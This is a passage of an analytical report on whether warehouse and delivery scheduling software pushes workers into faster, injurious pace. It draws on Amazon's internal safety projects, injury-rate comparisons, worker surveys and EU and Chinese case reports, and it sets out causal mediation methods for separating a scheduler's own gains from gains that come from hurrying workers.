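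Leaders refused to keep the pause and apparently also rejected a proposal to test more generous time off at some sites. According to an internal document from August 2020, they wanted proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". The team then suggested issuing automatic warnings to the slowest 3% of workers instead of 5%. Amazon used the 3% threshold when it restarted warnings that October, but later returned to 5%.

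Soteria's next analysis stated the problem in much the same form as the constrained learners in the simulation studies:

maximize the rate, subject to injury likelihood ≤ a set threshold

For pickers at robotic sites, the solution was 341 items an hour, up from 282, with no increase in injuries. Reaching it would have required full staffing, more than seven times as much unpaid time off, and many more warnings, even though the same document linked warnings to injuries. The committee found no sign that Amazon adopted this plan. The constraint allowed injuries to stay at their existing number, so a schedule could satisfy it without making anyone safer.

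In a later trial at a Washington warehouse between April and June 2021, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job. Musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, tendons and nerves, such as strains) fell by half. The average pick rate first dropped from 300 to 260 an hour, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. This was a short trial at one site, and the committee saw no evidence that Amazon made the scheme permanent. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation.

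In 2022 Soteria proposed leaving a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robotic container reached a worker's station. Amazon had a separate group of economists and scientists, Core AI, review the analysis. Core AI found no significant causal effect of speed on injury. It reported that faster workers had fewer injuries, with those averaging 250 items an hour injured at close to half the rate of those averaging 100. It suggested that slower workers might have more "frailty", meaning they were intrinsically more likely to be injured. Core AI recommended against testing the gaps, and Amazon dropped the trial.

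Faster workers can have fewer injuries even if speeding up is dangerous for everyone. Suppose a practiced picker handles 250 items an hour and has a 4% yearly risk of injury, while a newcomer handles 100 and has an 8% risk. If both work a fifth faster, their risks rise to 5% and 10%, but the practiced picker still has half the newcomer's risk. Separating the effect of speeding up from differences between workers requires following the same people as their pace changes, which Core AI's data did not allow. Core AI acknowledged in its report that some people might slow down before they report an injury. It also lacked data on targets, and noted that people with high targets might rush and get hurt more often per item.

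Amazon says it never used Soteria's work. An economist from Core AI testified that Soteria had not properly accounted for other causes, and he disputed its finding on the pause in warnings. The committee replies that Core AI examined only the proposal to slow the robots, and did so two years after leaders had rejected the first recommendations for business reasons. Both points have merit, and the documents are good evidence of what Amazon's leaders heard and decided but weaker evidence of how much speed raises the risk of injury.

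### Project Elderwand's limit on repetitions

Elderwand, which dates from around 2021, found that a picker at a robotic site could make at most 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks, before the repeated movement put excessive strain on the lower back. Pickers at these sites averaged 2,398 picks a shift, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000. Soteria's proposed rate of 341 picks an hour was 58% above Elderwand's limit.

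The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. This matches the share of picks that the limit would remove from an average shift (458 of 2,398), so the team may have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. Elderwand also estimated that each extra 100 picks raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9%. On that basis, removing 458 picks would reduce the risk by only about 3 to 4%. The two estimates may cover different injuries, but the benefit of the limit is much less certain than it would appear from the 19.1% estimate alone.

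To enforce the limit, Elderwand proposed changing Amazon's existing software, which suggests a 30-second stretch or breathing exercise once an hour at many workstations. The new version would have stopped assigning work to anyone ahead of the permitted pace until they took a break. Amazon ran only a preliminary trial, which the team designed to look for disruption to operations. By its own account, the sample was too small to test the effect on injuries.

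Amazon says that the pilot found the intervention ineffective. An Amazon witness gave a narrower reason, testifying that the software could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work. The pilot therefore doesn't show whether pickers who stayed below 1,940 would have had fewer injuries. Amazon chose other ergonomic measures and kept the optional 30-second breaks, although, according to an internal document, those breaks had not reduced recorded musculoskeletal disorders.

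### Lifting loads and back pain in Denmark

Most injury records miss pain that a worker never reports as an injury. The Danish researchers who later developed the Ergorithm, the rule for alternating heavy and light pallets, measured such pain from day to day. In *Association of objectively measured lifting load with low-back pain, stress, and fatigue* (2024), Bláfoss, Aagaard and colleagues followed 85 workers at ten warehouse sites for 21 days. They texted the workers twice a day, asking them to rate their back pain, stress and bodily fatigue from 0 to 10. They also used the warehouses' logistics systems to find the weight each person had lifted, for 941 working days in all.

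Workers lifted an average of 1,667 kg a day, and the most anyone lifted in a day was almost ten tons. The table compares heavier days with days when a worker lifted less than 500 kg. The estimates adjust for age, sex, working hours, earlier back pain, and various habits and working conditions.

| Weight lifted that day | Back pain after work | Back pain the next morning | Stress after work |
|---|---|---|---|
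| 500–1,999 kg | +0.59 | +0.46 | +0.12 |
| 2,000–3,499 kg | +0.98 | +0.75 | +0.19 |
| 3,500–4,999 kg | +0.93 | +0.73 | +0.03 |
| 5,000 kg or more | +1.26 | +0.97 | +0.72 |

All the differences in back pain are statistically significant. On the heaviest days, back pain after work averaged 3.8 points instead of 2.5, and most of the difference remained the next morning. Stress after work differed clearly only on the heaviest days. There was no clear link with fatigue. Fatigue ratings the morning after the heaviest days were 0.75 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 1.57, so the true difference could be zero or quite large.

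A system that monitors only how tired people feel could therefore miss a load that hurts their backs. A scheduler can also get the weight of a load in advance from the warehouse's existing records.

Bláfoss and colleagues recommend using those records to share the lifting more equally. By their own estimates, though, this may not reduce average pain, because pain rises most steeply at low loads. Suppose one person lifts 250 kg and another 6,000 kg. By the table, their pain is 0 and 1.26 points above the baseline, an average of 0.63. If each lifts 3,125 kg instead, both are 0.98 points above it. Sharing helps the person with the heavier load but raises the average. The confidence intervals are too wide to take this calculation literally, and it leaves out long-term injury, which may depend more on the heaviest days. But it is a reason to measure pain when testing a scheduler that evens out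 lifting, instead of assuming that pain will fall.

The comparison also mixes day-to-day changes in how much each person lifts with lasting differences between people whose jobs involve more or less lifting. Workers with bad backs may avoid the heaviest jobs, which would make lifting look safer than it is.

### Whose injury rate, compared with whose

Amazon's broadest reply to its critics is that its deliveries have become faster while its injury rate has fallen. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers and cutting steps. This is a fair objection to the claim that fast delivery requires fast workers, but it doesn't show whether faster pickers get hurt more often, because deliveries can speed up without pickers working faster.

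Whether Amazon is safer than other employers depends on the comparison. OSHA's usual measure is injuries per 100 full-time workers, which an employer calculates by multiplying its injuries by 200,000 and dividing by the total hours its employees worked. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the industry averages.

| Comparison | Amazon | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All recordable injuries, 2023: all US warehouses, including Amazon's | 6.5 | 4.8 |
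| All recordable injuries, 2023: warehouses with 1,000 or more employees, including Amazon's | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| All recordable injuries, 2024: warehouses of other companies | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Days off or light duty, 2024: warehouses of other companies | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Days off only, 2024: warehouses of other companies | 1.0 | about 1.5 |
| All recordable injuries, 2023: couriers and express delivery | 6.3 | 9.7 |

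Amazon prefers to compare itself with large warehouses because its own warehouses in this category average 1,400 employees. The Senate HELP Committee objects that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses are in this category, and that those 168 employ nearly 80% of everyone who works in large warehouses. The average for large warehouses therefore mostly reflects Amazon's own warehouses.

The Nation (2024) reported that Amazon had 79% of the employment in warehouses with at least 1,000 workers but 86% of the injuries. Other companies therefore had 21% of the employment and 14% of the injuries, which makes Amazon's injury rate about 1.6 times theirs. This estimate is rough because it counts jobs instead of hours, but it suggests that warehouse size explains little of the gap in injury rates.

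Amazon has a lower injury rate than other warehouses if only injuries that cause days off count, but almost twice their rate if injuries that lead to light duty count too. A company with plenty of light work can keep an injured person on site, so the same sprained wrist may count as a lost-time injury at one warehouse and a light-duty case at another. Across Amazon's American warehouses and delivery sites, the Strategic Organizing Center found that lost-time cases fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 workers between 2020 and 2024, while light-duty cases rose from 3.3 to 4.5. Injuries may have become milder, or Amazon may have changed how it assigns injured workers. The fall in severe injuries that Burtch and colleagues found at robotic sites could also partly reflect how injured workers were assigned, because they measured severity by days off.

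Comparisons with an industry's average injury rate also depend on which industry a site is assigned to. In its reports for 2021, Amazon moved 393 sites from the warehousing category to the courier category, where the average injury rate is much higher. The Strategic Organizing Center says the work at these sites had not noticeably changed. Amazon says it compares the transportation part of its network, which typically has smaller buildings, with other transportation businesses.

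Both sides also benefit from their choice of starting year. Amazon measures progress from 2019, when its warehouse injury rate was 9.0, well above the previous two years. Critics who start in 2020, the last full year before Amazon announced its goal of halving injuries, begin at 6.6. But Amazon had suspended warnings for slow work during much of 2020, so that year's rate was unusually low.

Amazon reports that recordable injuries in its American warehouses fell by 16% in 2025, while lost-time injuries stayed level. A 16% fall from 6.2 would bring the rate to about 5.2, which is a real improvement but still above the 3.7 at other companies' warehouses in 2024. Part of the improvement may reflect a wider trend. Occupational Health & Safety's *Private Employers Report Lowest Injury and Illness Count in Federal Records* (2026) says that American private employers had their lowest count in 2025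 since these records began in 2003. But a 68% drop in respiratory illness contributed to that decline, and illnesses of any kind make up less than 3% of Amazon's cases.

All of these rates include only officially recorded injuries, and the surveys in the next section suggest that many injuries go unrecorded.

### Trying to prove that pace is hazardous

Washington State brought the most direct legal test of whether Amazon's pace of work is dangerous. In 2021 and 2022, its Department of Labor and Industries issued four citations over unsafe conditions in Amazon's warehouses and accused the company of knowingly putting workers at risk. Amazon appealed, and a judge threw out the citations in July 2024 after six weeks of testimony, which included criticism of Soteria. Amazon says that the judge ruled the department had not established that the pace was hazardous, and that a further appeal upheld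 the decision. By December 2024, the state had said it planned to appeal again.

The ruling seriously weakens the claim that regulators can already prove this kind of harm. It doesn't establish that the pace was safe, because the department had the burden of proof. A picker's back injury can also come from the weight of the items, the height of the shelf or how she turns. A regulator who blames pace has to show how much of the risk would remain if the picker made the same movements more slowly.

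Federal inspectors cited several Amazon warehouses in January and February 2023. The remedies they considered feasible included fewer repetitions and longer or more frequent breaks. The cases ended without a ruling on whether the pace of work was hazardous. In December 2024 Amazon and the US Department of Labor reached a company-wide settlement, in which Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and take ergonomic measures. *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports that OSHA has extended its warehouse inspection program for five years.

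### Software, managers, job mix and turnover

The records link faster and heavier work to injury and pain, although Core AI and the Washington judge dispute or reject the link for Amazon's pace. They contain much less evidence about who or what set the pace. At a robotic warehouse, software decides when the next container arrives, managers set the hourly expectation, and the station keeps the picker in one place. A comparison of whole buildings measures the combined effect of all three. Soteria's variables come closer to separating them, but its most striking results concern warnings and time off, which are company policies. The Danish records show how much each person lifted but not why. A heavy day could result from the software's choice, a large order from one supermarket or a supervisor's decision to assign someone to drinks.

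Turnover is even harder to account for. If newcomers have 10 injuries per 100 workers a year and experienced staff have 4, a site with 30% newcomers would have a rate of 5.8 and one with 50% would have a rate of 7, even at the same pace. An analyst can adjust for experience, but if the pace drives people to leave, the adjusted figure leaves out part of the harm the pace causes. People who leave in pain also drop out of later records, so the remaining workers can look healthier than most people would be if they did the job.

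None of these data sets identifies a learning scheduler, so they can't show whether one learns to put pressure on workers because doing so improves its results. Testing the gap between containers that Soteria proposed would have come closest to isolating the effect of software. If Amazon had added the gap at randomly chosen stations and kept targets, jobs and staffing the same, a difference in injuries would have been due to the timing of the containers.

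## Surveys, workplace observation and case reports

Injury logs do not record the picker who skips a toilet break to protect her rate or the one who hides a sore wrist for fear of losing her job. To learn about such behavior, researchers have to ask workers or follow what they tell each other. This evidence also has weaknesses, because workers choose whether to take part and often know little about the software that directs them.

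### A survey of Amazon's American warehouses

Between April and August 2023, Gutelius and Pinto, two researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago, surveyed front-line workers at 451 Amazon sites in 42 states for *Pain Points* (2023). They had no staff list to sample from, so they recruited through Facebook advertisements aimed at people who named Amazon as their employer and at areas where many of its workers probably lived. Participants could win one of fifteen $175 gift cards. To catch impostors, the researchers asked for the code of the respondent's warehouse, mentioned a fake code in the question, and discarded responses from anyone who entered the fake one.

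Of the 2,369 front-line workers who started the survey, 1,558 reached the middle, and 1,484 of those gave enough personal details for weighting. Weighting gives more influence to answers from groups that the sample under-represents. For example, Black women made up 34.4% of the women in Amazon's workforce figures but 17.6% of the women in the sample, so each Black woman's answers counted about twice as much as the average woman's.

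Injured or angry workers may have been more likely to click on the advertisement, and weighting by sex, race and ethnicity can't correct for that. But a sample made up mostly of people with a grievance would probably not have given so many answers favorable to Amazon. 64% of respondents said that safety is a high priority at the company, and 61% said they could meet their rate without risking their safety or health. A quarter said the job had improved their physical health, though 40% said it had harmed it. The funders included the National Employment Law Project and Oxfam America, both of which campaign for workers' rights.

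The survey asked how often technology tracks people's work. Gutelius and Pinto compared the answers with those from a representative survey of hourly warehouse workers in general.

| Always or most of the time… | Amazon | All warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| technology can tell when they are not actively working | 77% | 47% |
| technology measures their speed in detail | 72% | 58% |
| someone or something ranks their pace against coworkers' | 58% | 46% |

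The two surveys offered different answer options, which may account for some of the smaller differences but hardly for the 30-point gap in the first row.

Many respondents said the pace affected their breaks. While 49% said they could take a break when they needed one, 44% said they could not. The required rate made it hard to find time for the bathroom always or most of the time for 23%, and sometimes for another 31%. Pressure to hurry also went together with injury and burnout:

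| How often workers feel pressure to work faster | Ever injured at Amazon | Burned out |
|---|---|---|
| Always or most of the time | 53% | 78% |
| Sometimes | 38% | 45% |
| Rarely | 28% | 23% |
| Never | 26% | 15% |

The pattern is consistent, but it doesn't show whether the pressure or the injury came first. A worker who has hurt her back may feel more pressure at a pace that didn't bother her before. Workers' own explanations give some further support to the idea that pace contributes to injuries. When asked what had contributed to their injury, 46% of injured workers named the pace or workload, about as many as named heavy packages (48%) or awkward movements (49%). They could choose more than one answer.

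The main survey covers only people who still work at Amazon, so it leaves out those who quit because they found the job unbearable. Gutelius and Pinto also asked a few questions of 307 workers who had quit. Of these, 18% gave the workload or pace as their main reason and 12% gave injury or ill health. In the earlier example of a scheduler that pushes tired workers, constant pushing was profitable because of departures like these.

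### Injuries missing from the official count

Among workers who had been at Amazon for a year or less, 31.6% said they had been injured there. Amazon's official rate for 2022 was 6.7 injuries per 100 workers. Gutelius and Pinto attribute much of this gap to injuries that workers don't report or the company doesn't record.

Workers' failure to report injuries can explain only part of the gap. About 64% of injured workers said they had told a supervisor or the company. If Amazon had recorded every injury workers reported and no others, its rate for newcomers would have been about 20 per 100, still three times the official figure.

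Some of the remaining gap must come from minor injuries, since employers don't have to record injuries that need only first aid. Among the injured, 27% mentioned a bruise and 20% a cut. Gutelius and Pinto doubt that definitions explain most of the gap, because their categories followed the official ones. But they can't say how many of the injuries the company should have recorded. New workers may also get hurt more often than the workforce as a whole, which the official rate covers.

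Self-selection could widen the gap too. For self-selection alone to turn a true figure of 6.7% into 31.6%, injured workers would have to be more than six times as likely as others to answer the survey. Such a large bias seems implausible when so many of the answers were favorable. A smaller bias is quite possible. For example, if injured workers were 2.6 times as likely to answer, the true figure would be 15%.

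Amazon's in-house clinics, called AmCare, may also lower the count by limiting treatment to first aid. Among injured workers who went to AmCare, 22% said staff discouraged them from seeing an outside doctor, and 12% said the clinic delayed their request for treatment.

Some workers also leave injuries unreported out of fear. Of the 179 people who explained why they had not reported an injury, a quarter worried about negative consequences, and nearly as many did not expect help. More than half said the injury was not serious. They may have been right, although repetitive-motion injuries often start mildly and get worse.

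Other injuries may go unreported because workers take time off instead. In the month before the survey, 69% of workers took unpaid or voluntary time off because of pain or exhaustion, and 34% did so at least three times. These figures include time off for exhaustion, so they are not a count of unreported injuries. But they add to the earlier doubt about whether the flexible time off in Amazon's Project Soteria prevented injuries or only kept them from being reported.

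Imperfect recall makes the long-run figures harder to interpret. Of those with less than six months at Amazon, 31% had been hurt there, compared with 53% of those with more than five years. If the risk stayed as high as in the first six months, about 98% would be injured within five years. Experience probably protects people to some extent, those who get hurt may leave sooner, and long-serving workers may have forgotten minor injuries from their first months.

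### How workers outwit the scanner

A survey with fixed questions can't reveal behavior that nobody thought to ask about. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research in three online communities of Amazon workers and on interviews with 16 workers, most in their twenties, each from a different warehouse. The researchers had no access to the warehouses. Many people they approached refused to talk because they had a confidentiality agreement with Amazon, were too tired, or suspected that the researcher worked for the company. The study therefore probably underrepresents the workers who are most afraid.

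According to the online discussions, a new picker has to handle about 200 items an hour, or 420 in peak season. One worker said that a 15-minute break counts against the rate, so people hurry afterwards to make up the missed items, which come to 50 at 200 an hour. The same worker described a site where managers treated 99.6% of the required rate as underperformance unless there was an excuse.

Workers have developed what they call "tricks" to cope with these numbers:

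- A picker with a widely spread route logs out of the scanner for five minutes. The software gives the route to someone else, and the picker logs back in, hoping for a better one.
- A worker with a printer on her cart prints the barcodes of the shelf and the item and scans both without walking to the shelf.
- A stower with ten copies of a book scans one copy and the shelf ten times, then puts all ten on the shelf in one pile.
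- Before a break, a picker leaves one last item unscanned and scans it on returning, which gains a few extra moments of rest.
- Two friends at neighboring stations scan items for each other so that neither appears idle during a trip to the bathroom.

Some of these tricks are better ways of working. Shelving ten books together takes less time than shelving them one by one, if the stower counts correctly. Other tricks leave a colleague with the slow route. All of them make the scanner record less reliable evidence of the worker's condition. A scan at the right shelf is normally good evidence that a picker followed an instruction, but scanning a printed barcode produces the same record. A system that learns from such data may infer that a distant shelf takes two seconds to reach, or that someone who has been away from her station has not rested.

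The tricks also differ from what Weitzman's ratchet model predicts, because these workers make themselves look faster than they are instead of hiding how fast they can go. This is probably because a slow worker is warned individually, while her own pace barely affects a target she shares with hundreds of others. Workers could still hold back together, but Cheon and Erickson found little collective action. They suggest that individual measurement and Amazon's resistance to unions may be part of the reason.

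Cheon and Erickson also apply an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory and found that he and his colleagues made a game of beating their quotas. The game relieved the boredom and gave them a sense of control, but it also made them work harder for the firm. Cheon and Erickson argue that the warehouse tricks work similarly and mostly serve management's goal of a high rate. If they are right, a worker can comply with a target and resist the system at the same time, and the two can't be told apart from her output.

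Managers interpret many of the software's figures. When it shows a few minutes without a scan, a manager asks the worker for an explanation and may accept it or issue a warning. Several interviewees said it helped to be on good terms with the manager. One said that managers also reassign hours in the system to improve their own figures, much as the 2026 reports on Amazon's staffing pilot described. A scheduler's effect on a worker can therefore depend heavily on her manager.

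One interviewee had helped run the picking process. She tried to vary people's work so that nobody picked all day, but when volume was high and she was trying to meet a target, she forgot and assigned someone to pick for ten hours. A record of her assignments would look just like the output of software that ignores fatigue.

### Monitoring and exhaustion across Europe

Amazon is an unusual employer, but Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) covers a broader group of workers, using the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. That survey selected people at random, which avoids much of the self-selection in the Chicago survey, and interviewed over 36,600 of them face to face in 35 countries (Eurofound, *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)*, 2026).

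In the EU, 19% of employees said a computer program monitors their performance, 18% said one allocates their tasks and 10% said one determines their working hours. These shares are far below the OECD's figures for European firms, partly because a firm counts as a user even if its software affects only a few employees. Workers may also fail to notice the software. Some of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees learned only by chance, after starting the job, how Amazon recorded their speed.

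In Eurofound's research, people under algorithmic management reported more job strain, which arises when the demands of a job exceed the resources a person has to meet them, such as autonomy and support. The link was strongest for monitoring and automated scheduling of hours, and weakest for automated task allocation.

Monitoring also appeared to make strain more harmful. People with both monitoring and strain reported slightly more exhaustion, slightly more conflict between work and family and slightly less engagement than expected from adding the two separate associations. Task allocation did not change the harm from strain, and automated scheduling seemed, if anything, to reduce it slightly.

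This result is mildly reassuring about software that assigns work, since allocating tasks is most of what a scheduler does. However, the average covers very different jobs. Algorithmic management is most common in finance and real estate, information and communications, and transport, so the figures combine bank clerks who get their cases from a queue with people who lift boxes. Everyone also answered only once, and employers may put monitoring software into jobs that were already demanding. If so, removing it would help less than the figures suggest.

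The harm also seems to depend on the country. Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found the negative associations for workers in routine manual jobs almost only in central and eastern EU states, while outcomes in the west were generally neutral. They attribute the difference to labor market institutions. But workers also report problems in countries with strong institutions. In FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024), a survey of over 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland, workers under algorithmic management reported less autonomy, more work and more stress. Union members may be more likely than other workers to notice such problems.

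### What a parliamentary delegation saw at Amazon

In late October 2026, seven members of the European Parliament's employment committee visited two Amazon warehouses in Germany and one in Poland. According to The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP* (2026), workers told them that opaque algorithms continually raise performance expectations, while managers denied monitoring individual employees. The delegation concluded that these accounts differed sharply. Its members also observed that the work was physically demanding and that automation had intensified the pace.

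Li Andersson, the left-wing politician who led the visit, describes the workers' complaint as a "doom loop". In *Europe vs. Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk*, Andersson (2026) writes that Amazon calculates the target from averages, so that working faster means having to work faster still. But she adds that the delegation could not form a clear picture of how Amazon uses its technology and data, and that workers themselves don't know how the company defines their targets. Their testimony is fairly good evidence that the required pace has risen, since people know when they have to hurry more. It is much weaker evidence that calculating targets from averages caused the rise, because managers' decisions or a busy season could also have done so.

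A list of past targets would help to settle whether quotas rise when people work faster. Newsroom Panama's *Amazon exports American working conditions to Europe* reproduces a BuzzFeed News investigation of sites in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. It mentions internal data in which quotas rose every week for at least a third of warehouse jobs. Amazon disputed the investigation's allegations. Even if the data are accurate, they don't establish that faster work caused the increases.

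*Wie überwacht Amazon seine Beschäftigten?* (Andersson, 2026) reports that German managers said Amazon measures work processes but never individual workers, and that supervisors naturally help anyone who falls behind. This denial is difficult to accept as it stands, because a supervisor who can't see individual results would have trouble knowing whom to help. In France, the data protection authority had documented indicators for each employee. The German managers may have meant that they don't punish individuals on the basis of such data, which is a narrower and more plausible claim.

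At Dortmund, Amazon told the delegation that a missed target leads only to a neutral feedback talk. In Walsroder Zeitung's *Arbeiten gegen den Countdown* (2026), Adrian Zempel, chair of the site's works council, replied that workers experience these talks as a serious consequence. He said that Amazon workers who miss targets in countries such as the United States, Canada and Poland sometimes get automated warnings, which German law does not allow. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the delegation, described a countdown that starts on a screen after each scan and a game in which workers compete to be fastest. The German and Polish sites therefore use some of the same methods to raise pace as the American ones.

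Both sides had an interest in how the visit turned out, since Andersson is campaigning for EU rules on algorithmic management and Amazon wanted to show its warehouses at their best. Amazon's executives had already presented their case at a hearing on 28 January 2026 (European Parliament, *Hearing on working conditions in Amazon warehouses*, 2026). In the company's *Opening remarks to European Parliament Committee on Employment and Social Affairs*, they reported that its rate of recordable injuries in the EU had improved by 31% over five years, and that about half of its German logistics staff had stayed for more than five years. A firm has more reason to keep workers healthy if they stay that long. In the Chicago survey, only 10% of workers had been at Amazon for more than five years, although heavy hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the difference.

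The Parliament had also heard testimony at a hearing that Amazon did not attend. The Brussels Times' *US tech giant Amazon accused of snubbing European Parliament again* quotes Agata Wypior, a trade unionist for Amazon workers in Poland, who testified that 44% of workers give up their meal breaks to meet productivity standards. The figure deserves caution because it comes from a union, but it is consistent with American workers' reports of trouble finding time to use the bathroom. A German union official said that no Amazon workers had come from Germany, because they were afraid of their employer.

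### Shrinking delivery times in China

The best-known report of targets that tighten as people speed up is a September 2020 article in the magazine Renwu about Chinese food-delivery riders, based on six months of research. *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020), Chuang's English translation, says the article drew 3.16 million views through its original link on the social network Weibo alone.

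In 2015 Meituan, one of the two main platforms, began using software in place of the people who coordinated its delivery stations, according to Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020). The software assigns orders based on restaurants' locations and preparation times and on riders' speed, and it keeps adapting to new data. When riders race to meet a time limit, the next limit is shorter. Lion Rock Tales' *China’s food delivery drivers ride the gig economy wave* reports that the limit fell by an average of ten minutes per order over three years.

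Suppose, for example, that riders can't risk being late, so they deliver two minutes inside the limit on average, and that the platform sets each new limit one minute above the latest average. If the limit starts at 40 minutes, the average is 38 and the next limit is 39. The limit keeps falling by a minute each round until riders can't go any faster.

It could fall even further if the records are wrong. In SHINE's *Delivery riders trending for wrong reasons*, a rider describes phoning customers when he is running late and asking them to click "order arrived" so that he avoids a fine. The platform then records a faster delivery than the real one. The article also reports minor accidents from running red lights, a practice that also saves time the software could wrongly count as efficiency.

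The evidence that time limits fell is stronger than the evidence about why. SHINE's rider was sure the times had shortened but had not tracked by how much. Better routes could also have allowed some reduction without anyone hurrying, and two competing platforms had a commercial reason to promise faster meals regardless of what their software had learned. Still, of the cases here, this one comes closest to a system that learns from how people react to its own targets.

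The platforms responded within a day of the article. Sixth Tone reported that Ele.me, Meituan's rival, would stop punishing riders with good records for late deliveries, and that Meituan would add an eight-minute buffer so that riders could slow down in traffic. A buffer's effect depends on how the platform calculates the next limit. In the example above, a one-off eight-minute extension would be gone after eight rounds. If the platform instead added eight minutes to each new limit it calculated, the limits would lengthen until riders no longer used up the extra time.

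Outsiders have trouble checking what changed for riders. The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm* notes that news of labor action in China is quickly censored. Meituan told the magazine that it had made substantial efforts to protect riders, including safety training, compulsory insurance and smart headsets, but none of these measures affects the delivery time limit.

In 2021 the authorities launched a crackdown that required the platforms to provide basic labor protections. Automatic penalties were still in use that November, when The Jakarta Post's *Battle the algorithms* (2021) reported that a Meituan rider, Zhuang Zhenhua, had delivered a meal on time but was recorded as late because of a glitch. The app immediately fined him half his earnings. By contrast, an Amazon worker whose scanner wrongly shows her as idle can at least try to explain the error to a manager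 before she gets a warning.

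## How to measure a system's pressure on workers

The delivery riders' shorter time limits could have come from better routes, from people hurrying, or from both, and outsiders didn't have the data to tell which. A firm that tests a scheduler before adopting it can collect that data. It needs to compare the scheduler with a reference policy, run the trial long enough to show whether workers tire or quit, and measure workers' condition as well as their output.

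### Splitting a gain in output

Suppose that pickers handle 100 items an hour under the reference policy and 112 under a new scheduler. Let Y(policy, worker state) stand for hourly output. A 0 means the reference policy or the worker state that goes with it, and a 1 means the new policy or the worker state that it produces. Then:

total effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

direct effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

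effect through workers = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

The direct effect is the gain the new assignments would bring if everyone stayed as fast, rested, skilled and compliant as under the reference policy. If replaying the new assignments at the pickers' old pace gives 105 items an hour, the direct effect is 5 of the 12 extra items. The other 7 are the effect through workers, the gain that comes from changes in the workers.

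These formulas come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits an effect by the paths it takes. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. The aspirin may itself affect the disease, so a manufacturer that wants to remove the side effect needs to know how well the drug would work without the extra aspirin. Similarly, a firm that wants to stop hurrying its pickers needs to know how well its scheduler would work without the hurrying. In the picking example, the firm would keep 5 of the 12 items.

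The split depends partly on a convention. Suppose the old assignments would yield 106 items at the new, faster pace. Working faster then adds 6 items under the old assignments but 7 under the new ones, because shorter walks leave more time to work at that pace. The formulas above credit the extra item to the workers. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that this makes the two parts add up to the total. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes an alternative that credits the item to the policy, making each part 6. Pearl's definitions would give 5 for the policy and 6 for the workers, which leaves one item out. A firm should choose its convention before the trial so that it can't pick the one that makes its scheduler appear to put less pressure on workers.

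An effect through workers is not necessarily harmful. In Wang and colleagues' model of ladder racks, it came from better-rested pickers. The effect is also a net figure, so a gain of 7 items could be 9 gained from hurrying minus 2 lost to fatigue. A scheduler can also hurt people without such an effect, for example by sending them to heavy shelves all day when their pain doesn't slow them down. The firm therefore has to measure health separately.

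### Replaying the new assignments

No ordinary trial shows Y(1, 0). Pickers under the new scheduler have both the new assignments and the new pace, and pickers in the reference group have neither. Pearl points out that randomizing two groups doesn't solve this, because nobody can observe what pace a person in one group would have kept in the other. An analyst has to calculate the missing figure:

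1. From the reference group's records, estimate how long each kind of task takes, given the shelf, the weight, the walking distance, the hour of the shift and the picker's experience.
2. List the tasks that the new scheduler actually assigned.
3. Replace each task's actual duration with the estimate, and rerun the shift in a simulator, since a slower picker also delays the next robot.
4. Count the items.

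At 100 items an hour, a picker spends 36 seconds on each. The replay gives 34.3 seconds per item, and in real shifts under the new scheduler pickers take 32.1, so better assignments save 1.7 seconds and faster work saves about 2 more. The scan rate alone can't separate these effects, because it rises both when people work faster and when their walks get shorter. Pace therefore has to be measured as the time a person takes to do the same task.

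*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) makes a similar calculation for a software agent. It compares a possible action with a baseline action in a model where the action can't affect the outcome through a chosen "delicate" part of the state.

The replay assumes that no hidden factor affects both pace and output. If a worn conveyor slows one station, the picker there will look slow in the records, and the replay will count the delay as part of her old pace. Pearl's formal version of the condition is that, among workers with the same recorded characteristics, the pace a worker would keep under the old policy must be unrelated to the output the new assignments would yield at any given pace.

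Factors that the scheduler changes are harder to handle. If the new assignments crowd the aisles, for example, and crowding both slows people down and lowers output, ordinary statistical adjustment for crowding would remove part of the scheduler's own effect. The analyst can instead estimate "interventional" effects, which *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) distinguishes from the "natural" ones defined above. This replaces each picker's own old pace with one drawn at random from comparable people in the reference group. It answers a slightly different question but requires weaker assumptions. Neither method helps if the new scheduler sends people to shelves nobody picked from before, because there are no old times to use.

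The replay also fails if the reference group reacts to the trial. Suppose its pickers hear how fast the others are working, worry about their own targets and speed up from 100 to 103 items an hour. Replaying the new assignments at that pace gives about 108. The direct effect is still 5, but the effect through workers appears to be 4 instead of 7. The trial underestimates the pressure because the reference group is now under pressure too.

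Measuring slow effects also requires separating them from immediate ones. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides the total effect of a policy into immediate and delayed parts, and divides each of those into a direct part and a part that passes through an intermediate variable. The paper applies this method to medical interns who received phone messages, such as reminders to take a break, meant to improve their mood directly or through more activity and sleep. Both immediate effects were statistically insignificant, but the delayed effects were significant and made up most of the total.

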